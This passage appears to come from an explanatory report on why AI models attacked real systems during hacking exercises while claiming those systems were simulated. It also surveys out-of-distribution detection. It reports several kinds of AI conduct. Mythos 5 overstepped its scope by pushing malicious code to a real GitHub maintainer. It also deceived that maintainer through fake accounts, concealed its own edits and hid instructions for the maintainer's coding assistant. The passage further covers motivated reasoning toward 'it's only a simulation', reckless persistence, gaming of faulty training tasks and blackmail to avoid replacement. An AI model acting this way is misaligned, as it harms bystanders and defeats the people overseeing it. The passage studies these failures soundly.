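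The method has limits. Changing the wording slightly, from "What's going on?" to a question about the real internet, often changed the answer. An inserted question also interrupts a run that had no human in it, so the answers show what the model would have said if someone had asked, which may differ from whatever guided its actions at the time. In other experiments, Anthropic edited the records to make the internet look more or less real, and these edits changed Mythos 5's statements more than its actions. Any edit may look artificial to the model, and a restarted run still contains the harmful steps before the cut, which may encourage the model to take more of them.

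Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint. Even if the descriptions are accurate, the model may have registered that a payment page was real without connecting this to whether it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

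### Real systems that seemed to belong to the exercise

Opus 4.7 doesn't fit Irregular's account that the models mainly believed they were in simulated environments. In its reasoning, it called the company's website and its users real, and when Anthropic asked during the attack whether this was a real operating company, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time. But it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system.

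Opus 4.7 inferred that the website must be part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When Anthropic asked it to divide its probability among three explanations, it gave on average 47 per cent to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27 per cent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 per cent to a real company with no connection to the exercise, in which case it was attacking a bystander.

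In replays of key moments, the model's unprompted reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It already had the information it needed to doubt its authority, as the software agents in the previous section often did, but rarely used it until asked.

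Earlier runs may have made the mistake easier to repeat by leaving traces of a break-in that could easily look like part of the exercise. Inside the company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI runs had left them behind. Late in its run, the model speculated that the organisers had added a user to the database to serve as the flag.

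The early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that the systems belonged to the exercise. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, although its prompt had described it that way, but it referred to the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning. It noticed that a group of machines had all started at the same time and inferred that someone had just set them up for a contest. It raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in about 1 per cent of its reasoning, all around the same part of the run. When Anthropic asked, the model always said that it was authorised.

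Checking only whether their target was real would not have caught the mistake either Opus model made. Both were wrong about whether the owner had consented, which they could not establish by examining the target's technology. The research model was wrong about both reality and consent. It first decided that the whole internet was a replica, then that its neighbours in the replica were other players' targets.

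### Possible origins in training

The prompt is the most obvious source of the belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to question whether what they saw was real. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open and doesn't leave the model with a false statement to explain.

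But a false prompt can't be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often reasoned there, too, as if real targets were simulated. Anthropic therefore searched its training records for a cause of this bias but found no single root cause.

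Models may learn to expect simulations because they mostly train in them. Suppose a clue is ten times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. If only 1 in 100 training situations is real, a model that has learned this rate should put the chance of a real system at 9 per cent after seeing the clue. If half the situations it meets after deployment are real, the correct figure is 91 per cent. This would be label shift, as in the example of the abandoned cans after the conference.

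This explanation alone doesn't easily account for the isolated-evidence test, in which separate copies of Mythos 5 with exactly the same training judged most of the outputs to be real. To explain that result, the learned expectation would have to apply mainly when the model is working on something that looks like an exercise. That is possible, since the model would have learned it from exercises during training, but Anthropic hasn't tested it directly.

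Impossible tasks may be another cause. Anthropic reports that faulty training tasks, especially ones that a model can cheat on or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In a review that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix for problems including broken tasks and rewards that a model could game. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use too long.

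The incidents resembled such tasks. One model's target had shut down, another model had disabled its own target, and Opus 4.7 had taken 1,800 actions without finding the flag. To see what models learn from faulty tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the same model without this training did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that training on faulty tasks can make a model recklessly persistent, but it doesn't show that such training makes a model falsely believe it is in a simulation.

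Anthropic found that in about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks in which it had to operate websites or applications, and in some of these tasks a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other people's accounts. In one case it noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then did it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

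In these episodes, the model was right that the websites and applications were simulated. The habit of treating a simulation as permission to break rules would carry over to the incidents. A model with this habit can justify breaking a rule that blocks its task by concluding that its surroundings are simulated, even when they are real.

It is unclear whether so few episodes could matter. In the ship dispatcher experiment described earlier, contradictory examples that made up 2 per cent of the final training data were enough to overturn a model's motive. That result offers little guidance here, because the share is 80 times smaller and the training methods were different. Within the tasks where the behaviour was concentrated, its rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.14 per cent as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding it. The comparison with later models is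 no clearer. Claude Opus 5 still showed the behaviour in about 0.21 per cent of similar episodes late in its training, yet it had one of the lowest scores for biased reasoning when Anthropic tested its models afterwards.

Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common, occurring in about 2 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. Of the flagged episodes, 42 per cent contained the argument that nobody would check whether the model had followed a rule, and only 0.5 per cent contained the argument that the situation wasn't real. If these episodes contributed to the incident, they probably taught a general skill of reasoning around obstacles, with "it's only a simulation" as one of many available arguments.

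Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 may also have contributed. One version had been trained on a few tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The other had not, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, partly because it suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. It now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 behave worse than later models.

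None of this fully explains why the most serious case involved Mythos 5. Anthropic later tested its models on 12 scenarios, running each five times and scoring biased reasoning from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 had a median of 4, while most older models had medians between 5 and 7. Anthropic's two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both had a median of 1. Better training environments may explain the improvement, but this is also only a hypothesis, because Anthropic did not track biased reasoning closely while training the two models.

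## Whether the false belief caused the harmful act

If the models attacked strangers' computers only because they took them for part of a test, the obvious remedy is a better test environment. The excuse runs like this:

1. The model believed that its target was simulated.
2. The belief was reasonable, given the prompt and what the model could observe.
3. The model would have stopped if it had known that the target was real.
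4. The fault therefore lay in the environment and not in the model.

Anthropic broadly took this view in July 2026, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Even then, it thought Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever the model believed. In September Anthropic revised its view and named two forms of misalignment. One was the biased reasoning described in the previous section, which counts against the claim that the belief was reasonable. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm, which counts against the claim that a better-informed model would have stopped.

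The open network was certainly a cause, but not the only one, because other models behaved differently in the same situation. Anthropic gave several models the record of Mythos 5's run, with the same false statement in the prompt and the same confusing clues, up to the point where it committed to publishing its malicious package. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent, and Mythos 5 in about 23 per cent. However, the comparison covers only the next turn, and newer models were not always more careful. When given the research model's record instead, Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the neighbouring machines.

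### Editing the evidence

Resampling approximates what a model would have done without the false belief, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers restart the model from a point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, and look at what changes.

Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 at action 58, when the model was exploring the network and had not yet harmed anyone, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. The edits added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that they were fake. The model then ran for five turns.

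At action 67, edits that made the target look real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of replays either way. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89 per cent of replays, again with no clear effect from the edits. In one replay, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

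Anthropic then added one line to the output, saying that the server was live on the public internet and was neither emulated nor a replica. None of the replays continued along the original route after that, but in 22 per cent of them the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

The effect of the added line shows that Mythos 5's view of reality influenced what it did. The more likely explanation for the unchanged actions is that the model needed to be nearly certain the situation was real before it would stop. "Might be real" can mean a probability of 2 per cent or 60 per cent. If the signs moved the model from 1 to 20 per cent, and it would stop only above 90, its statements would change but its actions would not. It would then be roughly true that the model would have stopped if it had known, but this excuses very little, because a careful agent stops long before it is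 certain.

Mythos 5 also seldom acknowledged that it could hurt someone if a server was real. Anthropic ended some replays by asking the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they might in 10 per cent of the unedited replays and 17 per cent of those with signs that the server was real, and the margins of error overlapped.

#### Reality or permission

Opus 4.7 already described its target as a real company, so Anthropic didn't expect more evidence of this to change the model's behavior. As expected, a registration record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. But when Anthropic added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the model mostly left the site alone, and nearly all of its remaining contact was reading. A firmer note in the user's instructions stopped the contact completely.

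Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment it recognised a real company's name. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one. When Anthropic wrote the first words of the model's reasoning to say that the target was real, the model stopped every time.

| Model and starting point | Change to the record | Continued (%) |
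|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | None | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Line stating that the server was live | 0 |
| Opus 4.7, at the real company's site | None | 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record of the business | 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner: access not permitted | 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | User's note: access prohibited | 0 |
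| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | 94.5 |
| Research model | Reasoning opens with a neutral sentence | 86 |
| Research model | Reasoning opens by calling the target real | 0 |

The percentages can be compared only within a single model. For Opus 4.7, they include replays in which it only read pages, and the zero for Mythos 5 refers to its original route.

Opus 4.7 probably attacked because it falsely believed that someone had authorised the attack. That belief could still support a version of the excuse if it had been reasonable, but the model almost never examined it.

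The research model's result is the best evidence that a model would have stopped if it had known the truth. But writing a model's reasoning for it both supplies information and skips the step where this model went wrong, which was drawing the conclusion from the evidence. In the unedited replays, the model could already see the real company's name, and that was rarely enough.

When Anthropic gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model left those machines alone in every replay. But it always went on to look for simulated targets elsewhere, and could easily have mistaken another real machine for one. Anthropic got better results by changing the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its original target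 dead. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of cases.

#### The effect of having started

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already begun. To test this, it restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context. It stopped in 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped.

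The rule was the same each time and remained in view, but the amount of the model's own work that came after it varied. An instruction given at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions may therefore have much less effect than the same instruction given just before the dangerous action.

### Weak evidence from inside the models

The claim that the model believed its target was simulated is harder to test than the claim that it would have stopped. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, but its answers contradicted one another, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic found five places where the model encountered a sign that it was real and noted that its next step would work whether it was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful.

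Anthropic looked for hidden doubt with a tool that measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. The tool detected activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The sentences about simulation contained no hedging. The higher rate is what one would expect if the model was less sure than it sounded, but the difference is small.

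The tool that describes internal activity in English produced similarly suggestive evidence. Anthropic applied it to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 4 per cent, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was in fact writing a justification, so the tool may just have described the text.

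The research model's ordinary answers are more informative. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. So the model accepted the principle that one must not attack real systems, but the belief that the target was simulated kept that principle from applying. These experiments can't show whether the model sincerely held that belief.

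### The attack on a GitHub maintainer

A separate incident lacked one part of the excuse, the false statement about internet access. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the models internet access, mainly to download tools, and had switched off the developers' safety filters. It ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43.

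In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods and turned to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a small public project unrelated to the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the maintainer objected, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press for approval, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

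The environment still had faults. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the model to think that the challenge couldn't be solved within its scope. But the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Its concealment doesn't show that it knew the maintainer was real, since a player might also hide from a simulated reviewer. In August, AISI said it could not be certain what the model had believed.

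#### Sixteen corrections and a prohibition

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's notes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's own study of the incident. They started from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had the system compress the record into a summary. The summary described the maintainer as a "persona", so they first replaced such terms with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 corrections, including that the account was older than the exercise, that the network traffic reached the live public internet, that the project's link to the exercise was a coincidence of names, and that an attack would affect real people.

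The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its commands so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person.

After about four corrections, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 corrections, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere above about 89 per cent, so chance can't explain it.

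The researchers then added a section to the summary, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the maintainers alone and undo what the model had done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but it held back in the other 22. The prohibition usually prevented the attack, which 16 facts had failed to do, much as signs about permission had stopped Opus 4.7 when signs of reality had not. The 3 attacks are slightly less defiant than they sound, because the prohibition was in a summary of the model's own work, where it has less authority than an instruction from the user, and the same summary still listed the attack among the next steps.

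Timing most likely explains why one line stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's experiment while 16 corrections had no effect in AISI's. Anthropic added its line to the latest output, before the model had done anything harmful. By the time of AISI's summary, Mythos 5 had already posted a message with hidden instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident fit this explanation. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in 13 per cent when a warning about harm to real people was inserted in its notes beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

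A correct belief seems to have a good chance of preventing the attack if the AI forms it early, but almost no chance of stopping the attack once it has begun.

#### Did the attack strengthen the belief?

Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs that the harmful act contributed to the false belief. In the 25 runs with all 16 corrections, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this. A grading model, given only the commands and their results, judged that in 18 runs the observations counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in 6 they were neutral, and in 1 they supported a link.

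The model's reasons were often poor. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file in the project that gave instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, and took the file to be bait. Plenty of human programmers have such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that a fair exercise needs a reliable way in, so the organisers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended way in, which was the point in doubt. In 21 per cent, it noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme.

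The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. AISI calls this motivated reasoning and thinks the likely motive is completing the task. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no access to the training data.

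#### Other models' answers and conduct

Most of the other models in AISI's comparison showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All the models were also given an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun. Kumari reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the record, three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5.

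One reason for the gap may be that a question makes the model consider something it otherwise overlooks. Among runs in which a model attacked, 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model attacked without stating any belief about whether the situation was real. It may still have assumed it was in a simulation, but then "it believed the target was simulated" describes a failure to consider the question more than a judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

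### Tests that really are simulated

Researchers can't safely repeat these incidents on the real internet, so they simulate them. Anthropic set up capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, and an automated auditor simulated the environment. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary task would produce.

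In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described something about the situation as fake. In 76 per cent of these runs for Mythos 5, the model called the whole environment simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people to be bots or actors.

This may support the excuse, since the models seem to hold back unless they conclude that nobody can be hurt, but the same pattern would appear if a model already inclined to proceed adopted whatever belief permitted it. Models that called their surroundings simulated in these tests were also right, and some of the "people" wrote like language models because they were language models. A model that notices this and then attacks may be reasoning well about the test, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did less harm because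 they concluded less often that they were in a simulation and acted less severely when they did.

#### Simulation awareness

A model shows simulation awareness when it states, rightly or wrongly, that its surroundings are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues measured this in a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They also recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

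GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it is unclear how it would have acted in a real exercise. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the others. Mythos 5 had the highest rate of attack even though it called outside services real more often than simulated, so a belief that the exercise was simulated doesn't explain its behaviour.

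A low score can also mislead. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, they mostly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning, such as failing to open an email account, so GPT-5.5's zero is poor evidence of restraint. The newer Anthropic models mostly cited scope or harm, but they also suspected that the test was about their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2 per cent of runs.

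Suspecting a test seems to have the opposite effect from believing in a simulation. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 worked in a simulated company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If believing a scenario is unreal generally made models more likely to cause harm, the rate should have been higher in the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested.

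I think the difference comes from what "not real" implies for the model. In a hacking exercise, it implies that the target is part of the game and nobody can be hurt, while in a story about office ethics it implies that someone is grading the model's morals. The two studies also differ in method. The blackmail figures group runs by whether the model called the scenario real, and whatever led it to do so may also have made blackmail more likely. Belief-editing experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers choose which runs get which evidence.

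Models also call real work simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for the company's internal traffic. Because most work is real, even that low rate can account for many of the tasks a model calls simulated. If 99 in every 100 tasks are real and the model recognises half of the simulated ones, 60 per cent of the tasks it calls simulated are real. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. That seems right for finding out whether a model is willing to break a rule, but a rate measured in a simulation still can't be taken as a forecast for real use.

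### How unlikely must reality be?

A model doesn't need to know whether its target is real in order to decide. Suppose an attack brings a benefit B if the target is simulated and does harm H if it is real, and let p be the probability that it is real. The expected value of attacking is

(1 − p)B − pH,

which is above zero only if

p < B / (B + H).

If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, the limit is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A ratio of 100 is not excessive here, because the benefit was a flag in a practice exercise and the harm was malicious code on strangers' computers.

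In the exchange described earlier, Mythos 5 first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. At that figure, attacking has an expected value of 0.95B − 5B, a loss of about four times the flag's value. Going ahead would make sense only if the harm were less than 19 times the benefit. However, the model was only about to register an account, and it promised to stop if it met apparently genuine identity checks. In the actual run, it responded to the demand for a phone number by looking for one.

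Opus 4.7 did worse by its own estimate, which was a 25 per cent chance that its target was a real company with no connection to the exercise. That is about 25 times the limit.

The rule allows hacking exercises. A player who has seen nothing odd may reasonably put the chance of hitting a real system at 1 in 10,000, and can attack freely. But seven independent clues, each twice as likely on a real system as on a simulated one, are enough to raise that chance to about 1.3 per cent. The player should then stop, despite still being almost 99 per cent sure that everything is fake. The belief's being reasonable is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems, because a reasonable belief can still be far too uncertain to act on.

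By the same formula, a model that continues when it thinks a target has a 50% chance of being real is acting as if the harm were no greater than the benefit. Anthropic's editing experiments didn't measure Mythos 5's probabilities, so nobody can calculate the ratio of harm to benefit it was using, but "proceeding regardless" suggests that it gave the harm little weight.

The rule has a weakness, which is that the model supplies p, and Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when challenged.

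## Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers who don't want to depend on a system's own estimate of its situation can add a detector, a separate calculation that flags inputs unlike the training data. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give its usual form. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more familiar inputs, and compares it with a threshold λ:

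- If S(x) ≥ λ, it accepts the input.
- If S(x) < λ, it raises an alarm.

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of foreign inputs (those from another distribution) that it accepts. Raising λ reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags every input has a miss rate of zero.

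Benchmarks commonly set λ so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass, then report the miss rate, which is the share of foreign inputs that also pass. Researchers call this rate FPR@95 because they count "familiar" as the positive answer, so an accepted foreign input is a false positive. Another common measure, AUROC, covers all thresholds. Like the AUC in the tumour study, it is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, in this case one familiar and one foreign input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write target error rates into a system's safety requirements, since they can't measure whether a system meets a demand for "a robust detector".

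### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of foreign inputs, c the share of them that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

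πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

If only 1 input in 10,000 is foreign, the same detector's alarms are right 0.2 per cent of the time. Developers seldom know π, the share of inputs that are foreign, in advance, so they can't use a benchmark score to work out how far to trust an alarm.

The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the first example, the detector accepts 9,410 inputs, of which 5 are foreign. That is about 0.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all inputs. But if the inputs are camera images arriving ten times a second, the detector also raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Successive images are similar and tend to produce the same mistake, so waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

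If 1 per cent of inputs are foreign, the false-alarm rate has to be just under 1 per cent for half the alarms to be right. It is hard to keep the rate that low without missing many foreign inputs. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, most detectors set to accept 99 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 30 per cent of the foreign ones, even in the categories meant to be easy.

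### How detectors score an input

Most current scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs are based on work published between 2016 and 2019. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using a classifier's confidence as a baseline in 2016. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017, and Kimin Lee and colleagues measured distances in a network's feature space in 2018. Around the same time, several groups found that generative models could assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

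#### The classifier's confidence

A classifier produces a number, called a logit, for each possible answer and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities. If the can-collecting robot's logits are 4 for "rubbish" and 1 for "in use", its score is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95 per cent.

Logits of 4 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 8 and 5, because confidence depends only on the difference between them. The maximum logit and the energy score also depend on the logits' overall size. The maximum logit rises from 4 for the first pair to 8 for the second, and the energy score rises from ln(e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 4.05 to ln(e⁸ + e⁵) ≈ 8.05. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that confidence and maximum logit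 often detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well with ten classes, but that the maximum logit can be much better with a thousand.

All these scores can fail to distinguish a difficult input from a foreign one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined images from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, that show objects from several of those classes. Classifiers had low confidence in any one label for these images, although the images came from the same source as the training data. Confidence-type scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores can also miss foreign inputs. On photographs of striped patterns, which belong to none of the thousand classes, the classifiers were as confident as on familiar images, and the scores did no better than guessing.

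#### Distance in the network's features

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer chooses a label. A common distance score uses them as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Compute the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages.
3. For a new image with features z, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for each class.
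4. Take the smallest result and reverse its sign, so that a larger score means more familiar.

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from their typical values, relative to each feature's normal spread. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 10, a difference of 5 is large for the first and small for the second. A simpler alternative uses the distance to the nearest training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) reports how many foreign images were wrongly accepted on one ImageNet model when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images (FPR@95): 48 per cent using confidence, 38 per cent using Mahalanobis distance, 32 per cent using the energy score and 29 per cent using nearest neighbours.

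Distance-based detection fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

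The detector may give useful features too little weight even when they are present. Restricting the calculation to the most useful directions improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the foreign images to find those directions, and the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

#### Disagreement among models

Developers can train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. Suppose one network gives a can a 90 per cent chance of being rubbish and another gives it 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the most possible with two answers. Each network alone has 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both networks had said 50 per cent, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement.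 The disagreement score can therefore distinguish cases where the networks learned different things from cases where the can itself is ambiguous.

Li and colleagues object that with enough training data the models would all agree, even on foreign inputs, so the score would no longer detect them. In their demonstration, detection got worse as the training data grew. But they trained only one layer on top of fixed features, and enough data eventually determine every parameter in that setup. Larger networks can agree on all the training data and still differ elsewhere, so disagreement may shrink less in practice, though nothing guarantees that they will differ on the inputs that matter.

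#### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of an input x under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, how likely x is to be foreign depends on how p(x) compares with the probability of x under the foreign distribution, so a low p(x) alone doesn't show that x is foreign.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally likely under the familiar curve, so a detector based on p(x) gives them the same score. But 2 is about 7 times as likely under the foreign curve as under the familiar one, whereas −2 is about 400 times less likely.

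An input can also be highly probable without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. Li and colleagues found that a generative model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they made it fit its training data less well. They also found that a modern diffusion model, the sort used to create images, could fail completely as a detector.

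### Current results

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) introduces a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images the detector accepted as familiar when it correctly accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Accepted (%) |
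|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | Handwritten digits | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (a hundred other kinds) | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 18.2 |
| ImageNet | NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 60.9 |

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test. It collected 655 foreign images that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly filed under one of its thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. The paper tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images (FPR@95), the best combination accepted 64.4 per cent of the foreign ones. If 1 per cent of inputs were foreign and equally hard to detect, about 7 per cent of the images it flagged would be foreign.

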